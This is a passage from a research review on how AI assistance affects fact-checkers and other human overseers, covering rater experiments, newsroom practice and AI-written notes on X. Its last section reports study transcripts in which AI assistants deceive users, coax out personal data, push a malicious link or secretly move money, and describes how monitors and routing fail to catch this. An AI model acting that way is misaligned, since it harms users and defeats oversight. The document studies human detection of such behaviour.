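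The final round had four groups of about 470 people each. One worked unaided, one saw only search results and evidence, and two saw the AI's full output, one with its confidence score and one without. On the 280 sentences with low AI confidence, unaided raters were right 74.1 percent of the time, up from 67.3 percent. Search results and evidence, which had helped less practised raters, made no clear difference. Raters who saw the full output with the confidence score were right only 70.0 percent of the time, a drop from the unaided rate that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004). The full output without the score also seemed to lower accuracy, but that could be chance.

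Raters with the full output had scored about 69 percent in the earlier experiment, so their accuracy barely changed between experiments, while unaided raters improved by 7 points. The AI was right on 60.5 percent of these sentences, so more accurate raters lose more by adopting its verdicts. A rater who would be right 67 percent of the time alone loses about 7 points, while one who would be right 74 percent of the time loses about 14.

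Practice may have helped individuals more than groups. The majority label of unaided raters was right on 85.8 percent of all sentences in the final round. The paper gives two conflicting figures for the first round, 80.6 and 84.7 percent. The final round had fewer ratings per sentence, which makes a majority less reliable. If 84.7 percent is correct, much of the individual improvement may have come from fewer careless mistakes, which a majority vote would have cancelled out anyway.

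### Paying for accuracy

More effort, like more skill, could reduce the advantage of having evidence. Without a bonus for accuracy, Jain and colleagues' raters scored 67.3 percent on the low-confidence sentences unaided and 73.3 percent with evidence, a statistically significant difference of 6 points. When the researchers offered new groups a bonus, the scores were 68.9 and 72.4 percent, and the 3.5-point difference was not statistically significant.

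The difference between the two advantages could be chance, so it doesn't prove that the bonus made evidence less useful. The groups with assistance and a bonus also started a week after the unaided group with a bonus. But the result fits the final round, and Jain and colleagues suggest that their assistant may not be useful to better raters.

### Why the raters improved

Someone who checks dozens of sentences can learn which searches work and which websites to trust, even without being told the right answers. Jain and colleagues think practice explains the improvement, but they did not test this by following the same people from round to round.

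**Selection.** The raters who came back may have been better from the start. Suppose half of a pool is right 85 percent of the time and the other half 65 percent, for an average of 75. If the better half is three times as likely to return, the returning raters will average 80 percent even if nobody has learned anything. For selection alone to explain the whole rise to 82.7 percent, the better half would have to be nearly eight times as likely to return.

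For an experiment on COVID-19 claims in *Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?* (2021), researchers hired 100 new online workers each month from May to August 2020 and invited earlier workers back, but only 11 to 33 of each 100 returned. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reports that returning workers spent more time on each statement than newcomers, and suggests that they are likely to give better judgments. This fits both explanations, since people willing to spend longer may also be more willing to return.

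New workers in July and August agreed less with PolitiFact's experts than new workers in May and June had, although both groups judged the same statements. A team that compares this month's assisted checkers with last year's unaided ones could therefore mistake a change in its workforce for an effect of the assistant.

Every round of the experiment by Jain and colleagues drew on the same set of sentences, so some raters may have recognised them. If the software assigned sentences at random, someone who rated 42 in the first round and 28 in the last would see fewer than one of them again on average. Even someone who took part in every earlier round would have already seen only about 5 percent of their final batch, so perfect recall could explain little more than one point of the overall rise. Recall could explain more of the rise on the low-confidence sentences, which the middle rounds used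 heavily. People could also join several groups in the final round, so some unaided raters may already have seen the AI's evidence.

The cause hardly matters to a team deciding what to show these raters now, because all four groups came from the same pool at the same time. It matters more for predicting what will happen elsewhere. A newsroom should expect its own staff to outgrow the assistant if the raters learned, but one with a stable staff may see no such change if the weaker raters left.

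### Crowdworkers and journalists

Journalists have far more practice judging news than most crowdworkers. In *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024) had 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists rate eight news items, each before and after seeing a truthfulness rating from a simulated AI. The researchers deliberately made the AI wrong on two of the eight.

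| Who judged | Alone | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 73% | 82% |
| Journalists | 88% | 89% |

Crowdworkers with the AI's help did better than they did alone, and better than the AI alone, which was right 75 percent of the time. Journalists gained almost nothing, but in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined, people who were better than the AI gained, on average, from working with it. The journalists may have gained so little partly because each made only about one mistake in eight items, which left little to correct.

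Some participants saw only the AI's rating. Others also saw either highlighted passages with a readability score or a written explanation. Among participants who saw the highlights, journalists were significantly more accurate than crowdworkers. The written explanation brought crowdworkers close to the journalists' level, and the difference was not significant. People had written these explanations, partly from published fact-checks, to imitate what a very good AI might produce, so real AI explanations could help less.

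Wrong AI ratings lowered accuracy among both journalists and crowdworkers, but journalists followed them much less. Journalists also reported less trust in the AI than crowdworkers did, except when they saw written explanations.

We can't conclude much more than this from a sample of 27 journalists. Each judged eight items, for a total of 216 answers. If each answer is counted as right or wrong, a score of 88 percent has a margin of error of about 4 points either way. Only 7 to 10 journalists saw each version of the AI, which widens the margin to 7 points or more. The finding that journalists resist wrong ratings is based on 54 answers about the same two articles, and they might have accepted wrong ratings of a different pair.

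The lack of a significant difference between journalists and crowdworkers given written explanations is also weak evidence that they performed equally well, because with only ten journalists in that group, the study could easily have missed a fairly large difference.

Asking people how skilled they are may not identify the better checkers. On a questionnaire about skills such as spotting misinformation and judging sources, crowdworkers rated themselves 5.73 out of 7 on average, and journalists 5.67. The paper's discussion nevertheless describes the journalists as having significantly higher media literacy. A newsroom that wants to know who needs help should measure how accurately its checkers work without AI.

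*Beyond Transparency* (Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues, 2025) appears to analyse the same experiment as the earlier paper, so it shouldn't count as a replication. It reports the same numbers of recruits and exclusions and many identical test statistics. It adds that accuracy varied more among people who saw written explanations, even though the typical participant did better with them. An explanation that improves average accuracy may therefore still leave some checkers worse off.

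### Judging without the assistant afterwards

Using an assistant could teach people to check better on their own, or it could take away the practice they need. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) points out that most experiments last a single session, so they can't show whether any effect persists.

In *Beyond AI* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), 31 people rated the credibility of nine climate posts from −5 to +5. They rated three posts without AI, then three with explanations and chatbots from OpenAI and Google, then three without AI again. The average rating fell from −1.20 to −2.29 with the AI, and was still −1.98 after the researchers removed it. People also cited evidence more often in their reasons than at the start.

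Every post paired a genuine scientific map with a misleading headline, so a lower rating always looked like an improvement. Someone who had become suspicious of everything would have scored just as well, and Liu and colleagues decline to call the change better calibration. The study also had no control group without the AI, so people might have become more sceptical from seeing one misleading post after another, or the last three posts might have been easier to doubt.

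In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) followed 67 people through three sessions over four weeks. In each session, people judged real and fake news items alone, discussed them with a chatbot, and then judged new items alone. The chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 points on the items they discussed. But accuracy on the new items fell by 15.3 points between the first session and the last, almost entirely because people missed more fakes.

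Accuracy at the start of each session, before people used the chatbot, fell less, and that drop could be due to chance. People may therefore have been tired or still relying on the chatbot, without having lost any lasting skill. Rani and colleagues also had no comparison group without AI, and 28 of their 105 recruits dropped out. They had removed the items their AI got wrong during testing, so participants had little reason to learn to doubt it.

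For arithmetic, there is a comparison with people who never had AI. In Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, people practised fractions with or without a chatbot and then attempted three problems alone. In the first experiment, the chatbot group solved 57 percent of these problems and the unaided group 74 percent. But the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, and weak participants with a chatbot could meet that threshold by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 43 of 163 people from the unaided group but only 6 of 191 from the chatbot group.

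In the second experiment, everyone took a test before the practice, and exclusions were based on that score. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6, with participants solving 71 percent of problems after AI use and 77 percent without it. Checking a claim is very different from adding fractions, but any test of an assistant can have the same flaw if people or claims are dropped after the help begins.

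### Retesting with a small unaided group

A newsroom should retest its assistant as its checkers improve, which requires them to check some claims without it. Suppose the Harwick newsroom has ten checkers who each handle 20 claims a week. Its software could withhold the assistant on a random tenth of the claims, or 20 a week. The selection should be random because checkers who chose for themselves would probably keep the assistant for the hard claims. On the unaided claims, checkers would still use a search engine but no chatbot, since the test would otherwise compare two kinds of AI help.

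A rough formula gives the number of judgments needed in each group:

n = 16 · p · (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the average accuracy and d is the smallest difference the newsroom wants to detect. This sample size gives about an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the usual 5 percent significance level. If checkers are right about 70 percent of the time, detecting a 10-point difference takes 336 judgments with the assistant and 336 without it. Detecting a 6-point difference, the gain from evidence among the less practised raters, takes about 930 of each.

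The unaided group can be smaller if the assisted group is larger. About 200 unaided and 1,000 assisted judgments are as informative as 336 of each. At 20 unaided claims a week, Harwick would finish in 10 weeks instead of 17. But somebody would have to establish reference labels for 1,200 claims instead of 672, without knowing which claims were checked with the assistant.

Suppose unaided checkers are right on 74 percent of claims and assisted ones on 72 percent. With these numbers, the true effect could be anything from a loss of about 9 points to a gain of about 5. A large gain is therefore unlikely, but the newsroom has not ruled out harm. It should then compare how long checking takes with and without the assistant, because it has little reason to keep help that slows checkers down without improving accuracy.

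To measure over-reliance, the newsroom would also need to add claims it knows the AI gets wrong, since 200 random claims would include too few. Detecting a fall in fact-checkers' accuracy on these claims from 60 to 40 percent takes about 100 of them in each group.

The formula also assumes that judgments are independent. If one group works with the assistant and another works without it, a few unusually good checkers in one group can distort the result. With 20 judgments from each person and a correlation of 0.05 between one person's judgments, the newsroom would need nearly twice as many judgments as the formula gives. Having every checker assess some claims with the assistant and some without it avoids most of this problem.

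But checkers who use the assistant all day may do worse on the occasional claim they check without it, as participants did after using the chatbot in the experiment by Rani and colleagues. That would make the assistant look more useful than it is. Harwick could reduce this risk by testing only each checker's first claims of the day and choosing at random which of those are checked with the assistant.

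New and experienced fact-checkers may need different help from AI, so a newsroom should compare results for each group before choosing one setting for everyone. It should test again after hiring many new people or changing the model. Between tests, it can have fact-checkers check a few claims without AI to see whether their own accuracy is rising or falling.

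## How newsrooms and platforms divide the work

Newsrooms mostly use AI to find claims, search documents and edit text, and leave the verdict to people. On the social media platform X, AI programs write whole fact-checks, and volunteers decide which ones readers see.

### What fact-checkers hand over and what they keep

For *Mapping AI uses and perceptions in fact-checking organisations in Mediterranean Europe*, Cuartielles (2026) interviewed 20 people at 19 organisations in France, Italy, Spain, Portugal and Greece between May and July 2024. All 19 organisations used AI or had used it. They used it most for the early work of monitoring social media and tracing images, then for transcription, translation and editing, and least for distributing finished articles.

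Several organisations also had chatbots collect background on a claim before anyone started checking it. FactReview in Greece used ChatGPT for short texts, Claude for longer documents and Gemini for the longest ones. The chatbot doesn't give a verdict, but its summary can still limit what the checker looks for, much like the briefs tested by Fan and colleagues.

Two Spanish organisations, Newtral and VerificaRTVE, said they used AI only for gathering and monitoring, while professionals identified disinformation. Newtral estimated that using AI had cut its time spent finding factual claims by about 72 percent.

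Check4Facts, in Greece, uses AI after its staff have finished their own check. A machine learning tool then analyses the text and its sources, and sometimes suggests sources the staff had not considered. The advantage of this order is that the tool can't influence the staff's own search. People often stick to their first answer when an AI disagrees, but they may find a new document harder to dismiss than a contrary verdict. Cuartielles gives no figures on how often the extra sources changed a verdict.

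The ten fact-checkers interviewed by Warren and colleagues in mid-2024 divided the work in much the same way. They were happy to let software find claims, because a bad suggestion does little harm, but they were more cautious about using it for evidence. Some used ChatGPT to extract information from long files, but one Ukrainian journalist had stopped trusting it for facts after it gave wrong answers about Ukrainian public figures. When they couldn't settle a claim from documents, they phoned officials or academics.

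The fact-checkers kept the verdict for themselves and often reached it as a group. At one Polish organisation, the whole team must agree before an article is published. Several fact-checkers found it hard to explain how they reached a verdict, and one called it instinct. They doubted that software could handle misleading quotations or cultural background.

The fact-checkers interviewed by Hrckova and colleagues did not want help with verdicts either, because they enjoyed that part of the job. To find out where help was most needed, Hrckova and colleagues then surveyed 24 European fact-checkers in the spring of 2022, before ChatGPT existed. They scored each of 13 problems as

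importance = median frequency × median difficulty

The frequency scale ran from 1 (never) to 6 (several times a day), and the difficulty scale from 1 (no problem, I like doing it) to 5 (I really need help). The biggest problems were monitoring, finding evidence in obscure official documents, statistics and videos, and finding other copies of a false claim. One fact-checker said tracking down copies took about half of the team's time.

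This score measures which tasks people want relief from. A task they do several times a day and enjoy scores 6 × 1 = 6, while a harder one they do less often might score 3 × 4 = 12. But people can enjoy a task and still make mistakes at it, so the lack of demand for help with verdicts doesn't show that such help would be useless.

### Where fact-checkers do accept an AI verdict

Fact-checkers make an exception for images, audio and video that may be AI-generated. Some of the fact-checkers Warren and colleagues interviewed upload a suspicious file to a detection tool, which returns a verdict and a percentage. An Indian fact-checker described being about 50 percent sure that a file was fake and feeling more confident once the tool also labelled it fake.

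How much a positive result should raise a fact-checker's confidence that a file is fake depends on how often the detector is wrong. Suppose a detector flags 80 percent of fakes and 20 percent of genuine files. If the checker was 50 percent sure the file was fake, a positive result should raise that to 80 percent, regardless of the percentage the detector displays.

Five of the ten interviewees ran the same file through several tools. If a second detector is equally good and makes its errors independently, a second positive result raises the probability that the finding is correct from 80 percent to 94 percent (0.8² ÷ (0.8² + 0.2²)). If both detectors make the same errors, the probability stays at 80 percent. Tools trained on similar examples probably fall between these two cases.

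Six of the organisations in the study by Cuartielles had found tools such as Hive and Hugging Face unreliable for detecting synthetic images. The tools' percentage scores are also awkward to publish. The Spanish organisation Maldita.es said it can't tell readers that something is 80 percent false, so it prefers to explain how someone may have used AI to make it.

Language and money also affect what fact-checkers can hand over to AI tools. A Nigerian journalist told Warren and colleagues that most AI tools did not understand African accents. He also couldn't afford the paid versions of some tools that find claims in live debates. A Polish fact-checker avoided paid AI detectors because she thought readers should be able to repeat her checks with the same tools.

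### The explanations fact-checkers ask for

Warren and colleagues also asked what an AI tool should show its users, and found that the answer changes from step to step.

| Step | What fact-checkers use AI for | What the tool should show |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing claims | Monitoring, filtering and ranking | Search keywords and what made a claim stand out |
| Finding evidence | Searching, locating photos, summarising files | Search terms, sources checked, and each source's relevance and credibility |
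| Reaching a verdict | Detecting manipulated media | The evidence used, the reasoning from it and the causes of any uncertainty |
| Writing it up | Editing, summarising, translating | Enough detail for someone else to repeat the check |

Most of the fact-checkers cared little about how claim-spotting software works. They cared much more about evidence and verdicts, and wanted the tool's work described in the terms they use for their own. An American journalist recalled a tool that came with a 20-page academic paper on deep learning, which was no use to her. She would rather be told that the tool had searched a person's posts from the past 12 months and narrowed them down with certain keywords.

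The fact-checkers also wanted tools to give reasons for any uncertainty they report. One Polish fact-checker said that a bare score of 70 percent would make him more sceptical, but that he would welcome a warning that the only report with the necessary data came from a scientist whose papers had often been retracted. Warren and colleagues add that a tool should recognise when the evidence for a verdict is unavailable and identify what is missing, so that the checker can ask an expert for it.

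The interviewees disagreed about whether an explanation has to match what the tool really did. Three wanted one that was easy to understand and pass on to readers, even if it didn't reflect the tool's inner workings. Another worried that the method described in the explanation might be made up.

Developers can make an assistant's search traceable without relying on the model to describe it. Ordinary software can record every query the assistant sends, every page it opens and every passage it keeps, and a checker can repeat those steps. A model's written account of why it reached a verdict is much harder to verify.

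Interviews show what fact-checkers use and would like, but not whether it makes their verdicts more accurate. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, the AI's reasoning and verdicts often misled raters. Fact-checkers who ask for a reasoning path might use it more carefully than those raters did, but the interviews didn't test this.

### Der Spiegel's tool for checking its own articles

The German magazine Der Spiegel has one of the world's largest fact-checking departments, but publishes too many articles to check them all. The Online News Association's *Case Study* describes an AI tool, then still in beta, that the department built to help.

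A checker pastes in the text of an article, and a language model extracts the factual statements, such as names, dates and places. AI agents then compare each statement with information from the model's training and with web search results. The tool gives each statement a confidence score, flags those with low scores and supplies sources. The checker investigates the flagged statements. The prototype contained only parts of this design, and a search of the magazine's own archive was still being planned.

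The case study names greater speed and accuracy as intended benefits but reports no measurements of either.

As with claim-spotting software, the flags help most with articles that nobody would otherwise have checked. They could do harm when a checker would have read the whole article line by line, because they may draw attention away from the unflagged passages.

According to the case study, human review ensures that all critical information is verified before publication. But the review it describes covers only flagged statements, so it would miss any error the AI is confident about. Der Spiegel would need to check some unflagged statements too.

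### AI-written notes on X

Community Notes is X's system for adding corrections and context to posts. Users propose short notes with sources, and other users rate them as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note publicly only if its score is high enough, and the score depends on approval from people who have usually disagreed in past ratings. X now also lets people run AI programs that write notes, and it labels those notes as AI-created.

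Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran one of these programs from November 2025 to January 2026. It wrote 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. They compared these with 1,332 human-written notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

The program started with posts that users had flagged as possibly misleading. A version of xAI's Grok model searched the web and X for evidence. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, then decided whether each post needed a note. It skipped 29 percent of the posts because readers were unlikely to find them misleading and 7 percent for lack of evidence. It wrote notes for the rest, and automatic checks tested the links, the length and whether each note sounded like opinion.

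In most newsrooms, AI gathers material and a person writes the fact-check. When AI fact-checks a post on X, it does the research and writes the text, and people only flag the post and rate the result. These raters have less to go on than a newsroom editor who can ask the writer how they know something. They can open the links, but X doesn't require them to repeat the search.

### How people rated the notes

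Raters generally preferred the AI's notes. The table gives average ratings from 0 (not helpful) to 100 (helpful), calculated from one of Li and Bakker's statistical models. X infers each rater's political leaning from their past ratings.

| Raters | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 85 | 75 |
| Neutral | 88 | 79 |
| Right-leaning | 74 | 73 |

Li and Bakker conclude that AI notes do better across the political spectrum, but on the right the advantage is only about one point. Their main model describes the same pattern as a curve. If x is a rater's position, with negative numbers on the left and positive numbers on the right, the AI's advantage on a scale from 0 to 1 is

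0.104 − 0.087x − 0.190x²

The advantage is greatest slightly left of centre and disappears at about x = 0.55, which is within the range X classes as right-leaning (anyone above 0.15). This matters because a note needs support from both sides before X will show it.

AI notes also have a smaller advantage when compared with human notes on the same post. People who rated both gave them equal ratings 71 percent of the time, rated the AI note higher 16 percent of the time, and rated the human note higher 13 percent of the time.

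X showed the public 13 percent of the AI's notes and 18 percent of the human ones. Timing may explain this. AI programs can write a note only after enough users have flagged a post, while people can write one at any time. On posts that had both kinds, 66 percent of the human notes came first. The typical human note received 51 ratings and the typical AI note 22, and X's formula pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero.

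To correct for this, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI's notes then scored slightly higher, at 0.21 compared with 0.18. They were also slightly more likely to qualify for public display, but that difference could easily be chance.

The AI's advantage was largest on posts about health and medicine, and about conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, where good sources are easy to find. It was small or absent on posts about AI-generated content, probably because the program had no tools for detecting it. The advantage was also larger for text-only posts than for posts with images or video. Li and Bakker treat these comparisons as exploratory.

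**What raters liked and disliked.** Raters can attach reasons to their ratings. The first row below shows the share of favourable or mixed ratings with that reason attached, and the other rows show the share of unfavourable or mixed ratings.

| Reason | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Good sources | 58% | 51% |
| Argumentative or biased | 15% | 22% |
| Note not needed | 37% | 26% |
| Incorrect | 24% | 23% |

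Raters found the AI's notes better sourced and more neutral than human notes. The AI's notes cited Reuters far more often and posts on X far less often. The program's main weakness was choosing what to check, since it sometimes took jokes, satire or opinions literally and corrected them. Fact-checkers interviewed by Cuartielles also worried that AI misses tone and context.

Raters who found fault with a note called it incorrect about equally often whether a person or the AI had written it. This is the closest measure of accuracy in the data, but it reflects only what raters believed. A fluent note with respectable links could be rated well and still be wrong. Raters also knew which notes the AI had written, which may have biased them for or against those notes.

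A wrong note can cause harm even if X never approves it. Columbia Journalism Review describes a draft note that misidentified a video of a "No Kings" protest. Only some users could see the note, but screenshots spread, Senator Ted Cruz based a post on it, and people accused the broadcaster MSNBC of manipulation. An AI program that writes hundreds of drafts creates many more chances for this to happen.

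### What fact-checkers think of AI note writers

For *Fact-checking at a crossroads*, Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026) interviewed 29 professional fact-checkers between May and September 2025. The fact-checkers' organisations operate in 41 countries. Many thought AI could usefully draft notes, combine several contributors' notes into one and find existing fact-checks. But they worried about invented sources and about systems that don't understand local politics or language. Many insisted that AI should not publish notes without human review.

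X technically meets that condition, because a note appears only after people have rated it. But a volunteer's rating is a much weaker review than the full recheck an article gets at Full Fact.

X announced its AI note writers in June 2025, after these interviews had begun, so the participants were mostly judging an idea rather than a system they had seen working. They also have a stake in the answer, since platforms have presented community notes as an alternative to paying professional fact-checkers. Still, they had predicted that AI would fail to understand context, and the AI in Li and Bakker's test had much the same trouble with satire.

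Most of them wanted volunteers to handle simple, low-stakes claims, such as an old photo presented as new, and professionals to handle claims that are complex, hotly disputed or potentially harmful. Bozkurt and colleagues turn this into a three-part model in which AI sorts the posts that users flag and helps with drafting, volunteers write notes on the easier posts, and fact-checkers investigate the rest. Volunteers can also pass claims on to the fact-checkers.

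The weak point of this model is that AI sorts the claims and so determines which ones get expert attention, even though the fact-checkers did not want it to decide what is true. If the AI classes a dangerous medical rumour as simple, a professional may never see it. Letting volunteers pass claims on to professionals reduces this risk if the volunteers recognise the danger. A platform could also send fact-checkers a random sample of the posts that the AI classed as simple.

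Li and Bakker cite a May 2026 *Indicator* article reporting that eight AI bots write half of X's community notes. If those bots use similar models and searches, agreement between them is weak evidence that a note is right.

### The missing newsroom experiment

Tests of AI on claims from professional fact-checks have often not involved fact-checkers. In 2023, PolitiFact gave ChatGPT 40 claims from its own fact-checks and concluded that it was not yet a reliable fact-checking tool. A later test, reported in the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, gave language models summaries of PolitiFact's published articles, which raised the best score from 0.27 to 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is encouraging only for claims that someone has already checked. Neither test shows how well professionals would perform with the AI's help.

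No experiment has yet tested professional fact-checkers on claims from their own queue while randomly varying the AI help they get with each one. In such an experiment, software would randomly assign each claim no AI help, source passages, or passages with a verdict and reasons. A separate team that never sees the AI's output would establish the right answers. Researchers would record the time taken and measure the fact-checkers' accuracy separately for claims the AI got right and claims it got wrong. The experiment by Schmitt and colleagues came closest, but it included few journalists and used a simulated AI.

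A magazine could test a tool like Der Spiegel's on draft articles with known errors. Three checkers would read each article, one without the tool, one with its flags visible from the start, and one who sees the flags only after finishing an ordinary check, much as Check4Facts does. The errors the tool fails to flag matter most, and about 100 of them would be enough to reveal a large drop in the share that checkers find. If the tool misses a third of all errors, the magazine would need about 300 errors, or 100 articles with three each.

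Community Notes would be easier to test because the notes and ratings are public. Professional fact-checkers could check a random sample of AI and human notes, including those X never displayed, without being told who wrote them. If about 10 percent of one kind and 5 percent of the other are wrong, roughly 440 notes of each kind would usually be enough to detect the difference. Li and Bakker's data contain about three times that many of each. The same sample would also show whether notes that raters find helpful are more likely to be correct.

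## Whether the findings hold for other oversight tasks

Besides checking facts, people who oversee AI systems may have to judge whether an AI agent is secretly working against its user, whether a robot should refuse an instruction, or whether a program has a security hole. In experiments on such tasks, as in fact-checking, seeing the AI's answers seems to make people worse at catching its errors. Routing has helped less than it did in fact-checking, and the two largest experiments did not include evidence-only assistance.

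### Routing on a wider range of tasks

For *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected 1,886 questions from nine existing tests. Some needed a web search or a careful reading of a long story. Others were logic puzzles or expert science questions, and about 300 were transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving someone. GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and three to five online workers answered it without the researchers' assistant. The workers could use the web and other AI tools, as long as they did not rely on AI alone.

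On 952 test questions, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9 percent of the time and the workers' majority label was right 49.9 percent of the time. The best routing rule reached 69.3 percent, a net gain of about four questions. The experiment had about a 5 percent chance of detecting a gain that small, so the true gain could be zero. In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, routing to unaided raters gained 1.6 points.

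A perfect router would have gained much more, because on 8.9 percent of all questions people were right and GPT-5-mini was wrong. Shi and colleagues found an even larger potential gain on 3,957 questions from eight tests, which they chose because both people and AI make mistakes on them. The tasks included spotting deception, choosing the better of two chatbot replies, and deciding whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. The majority label from three unaided raters was right on 62.5 percent of the questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, was right on 65.3 percent. A perfect router choosing between them would have been right on 78.0 percent.

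Pairing a model with a second AI would have helped less than pairing it with people. On the test questions, a perfect router choosing between Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash would have scored 74.9 percent, compared with 78 to 79 percent for either model paired with people.

The real routers captured almost none of this. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence score, calibration method and human-AI pairing. On average, routing was 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, even though the researchers picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results. A few rules did slightly better. One chose whichever source gave its answer more consistently, Sonnet or the three raters, and raised accuracy on the whole test set from 67.0 to 67.9 percent.

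Routing by confidence works only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. On the deception transcripts, Xu and colleagues found that a right answer had about a 50 percent chance of getting a higher confidence score than a wrong one. Calibration can't fix this, because the scores don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On the robot instructions, people correctly refused 39 unsafe requests that Sonnet accepted in all five of its attempts. The router kept Sonnet's answers because they were consistent.

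The type of question might be a better guide than confidence to when to rely on a person or the AI. In transcripts where an AI tutor had a hidden goal, people caught attempts to coax personal information out of the user, while GPT-5-mini caught suspicious links and code. Shi and colleagues wrote rules based on such patterns and had a language model use them to route the questions in their own study. This did about a point worse than using the AI alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Rules learned on one set of tasks did not carry over to the next.

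### Showing people several possible answers

Xu and colleagues also tested whether people do better when they see more than one AI answer. They chose the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident and showed new workers its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Another group worked through subtasks, described below. The table covers 122 test questions, of which GPT-5-mini got 46 right.

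| What people saw | q1 | q0 | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 43.5% | 19.3% | 28.4% |
| Two likeliest answers | 60.9% | 24.6% | 38.3% |
| Subtasks | 35.8% | 20.5% | 26.3% |

Seeing two answers raised accuracy by about 10 points, to roughly the level of GPT-5-mini alone (37.7 percent). Most of the gain came from questions the AI got right. The 5-point rise on questions it got wrong could be due to chance. The accuracy of the majority label rose by only about 3 points, so combining the votes of several unaided people already gave much of the benefit.

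When the AI's own answer was wrong, participants still adopted an AI suggestion in 61 percent of responses, which Xu and colleagues call over-reliance. But they did no worse on those questions than people who saw no suggestions. That group got fewer than one in five right, so the suggestions could not have lowered accuracy much.

Shi and colleagues found tasks on which people did better without AI help. They showed raters three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, without its confidence, to discourage them from picking the model's top answer. A separate group worked through subtasks with Gemini. In the table, "the AI" means the model that provided the help, and figures marked "about" are calculated from the published changes and overall scores.

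| Help | AI | q1 | q0 | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Sonnet | about 76% | 36.7% | 62.5% |
| Three candidate answers | Sonnet | about 84% | 20.6% | 61.7% |
| None | Gemini | about 78% | 36.2% | 62.5% |
| Subtasks | Gemini | about 89% | 21.8% | 64.5% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but people corrected far fewer of the AI's errors. The drop in corrections also lowered the best score a router could reach, from 78 to about 72 percent with candidate answers and from 77 to about 71 percent with subtasks.

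Hiding the AI's ranking did not make people's choices independent of it. On one deception test, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11 percent of the time. Sonnet's top answer may have come with the most persuasive explanation, or people and AI may tend to favour the same wrong answers.

In one transcript, for example, an assistant told a user that they were statistically less likely to have an eating disorder, which assumed the user was male. It then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three unaided raters called this deceptive. The three assisted raters saw candidates that included an explanation that the second statement was truthful, and two of them accepted it.

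Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies and can't show that they assigned people at random, so the comparisons don't cleanly measure the effect of the assistance. On the 640 robot instructions, the unaided ratings came from only 11 people, compared with 21 who saw candidate answers and 43 who saw subtasks, so a few unusually careful people could have made unaided work look better.

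On two of the eight tests, which supply 39 percent of the questions, the AI that helped raters was also weaker than the AI used for comparison. Sonnet and Gemini could search the web when answering those questions themselves, but not when helping raters. On one of the two, a test of factual search, candidate answers lowered people's accuracy by 26 points. An assistant that could search the web might have lowered it much less.

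But poor search can't explain the whole pattern. On detailed unsafe plans for household robots, where neither AI needed to look anything up, people's accuracy fell from 89.7 percent to 81.2 percent with candidate answers and to 84.9 percent with subtasks.

### Splitting a question into subtasks

Subtask delegation breaks a question into smaller ones and asks people only for the answers the AI is unsure of. In the version Xu and colleagues tested, GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine subtasks, answered them, and gave each answer a confidence score. People had to answer the subtasks that scored below 80 percent, about a fifth of the total, and could correct GPT-5-mini's answers to the rest. GPT-5-mini then combined the results into a final answer.

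This worked on some kinds of question and failed completely on others. The table shows how many answers were right, with the majority label counted as the human answer. With so few questions, only the largest differences are meaningful.

| Type of question | People alone | With subtasks | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual search | 9 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Long stories | 6 of 16 | 10 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
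| Expert science | 6 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Deception | 9 of 17 | 0 of 17 | 14 of 17 |

Factual questions often split into separate lookups. To find out who won the US presidential election in the year Nancy Pelosi was born, someone can look up the year and then the election. GPT-5-mini often had low confidence in a particular step, which people could settle with a search engine.

On the long stories, GPT-5-mini was confident about more than 99 percent of the subtasks, so people had almost nothing to answer. People with subtasks did exactly as well as the AI alone. The gain came from the AI picking out the relevant passages and answering from them.

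On the deception transcripts, GPT-5-mini divided the topic of the conversation into subtasks and left out the question it was supposed to answer. In one transcript, an AI tutor giving gardening advice tried to get the user to click a malicious link. The ten subtasks were about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away, and none covered whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. In another, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. GPT-5-mini produced 14 subtasks on matters such as spreadsheet columns and payment checks, answered them all confidently, and left nothing for people to do.

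The paper's introduction lists a change of 0 points for deception, but the detailed results show accuracy falling to 0 percent. That is strange for a yes-or-no question, because an assistant that always answered "not suspicious" would have been right on every harmless transcript, about a third of the full set. Some of the final answers may not have addressed the question.

The approach failed on the expert science questions for a different reason. Many required people to weigh several technical constraints at once, and the workers lacked the knowledge to do it. Sometimes GPT-5-mini was confident about every subtask and still reached the wrong answer, so nobody had a reason to step in.

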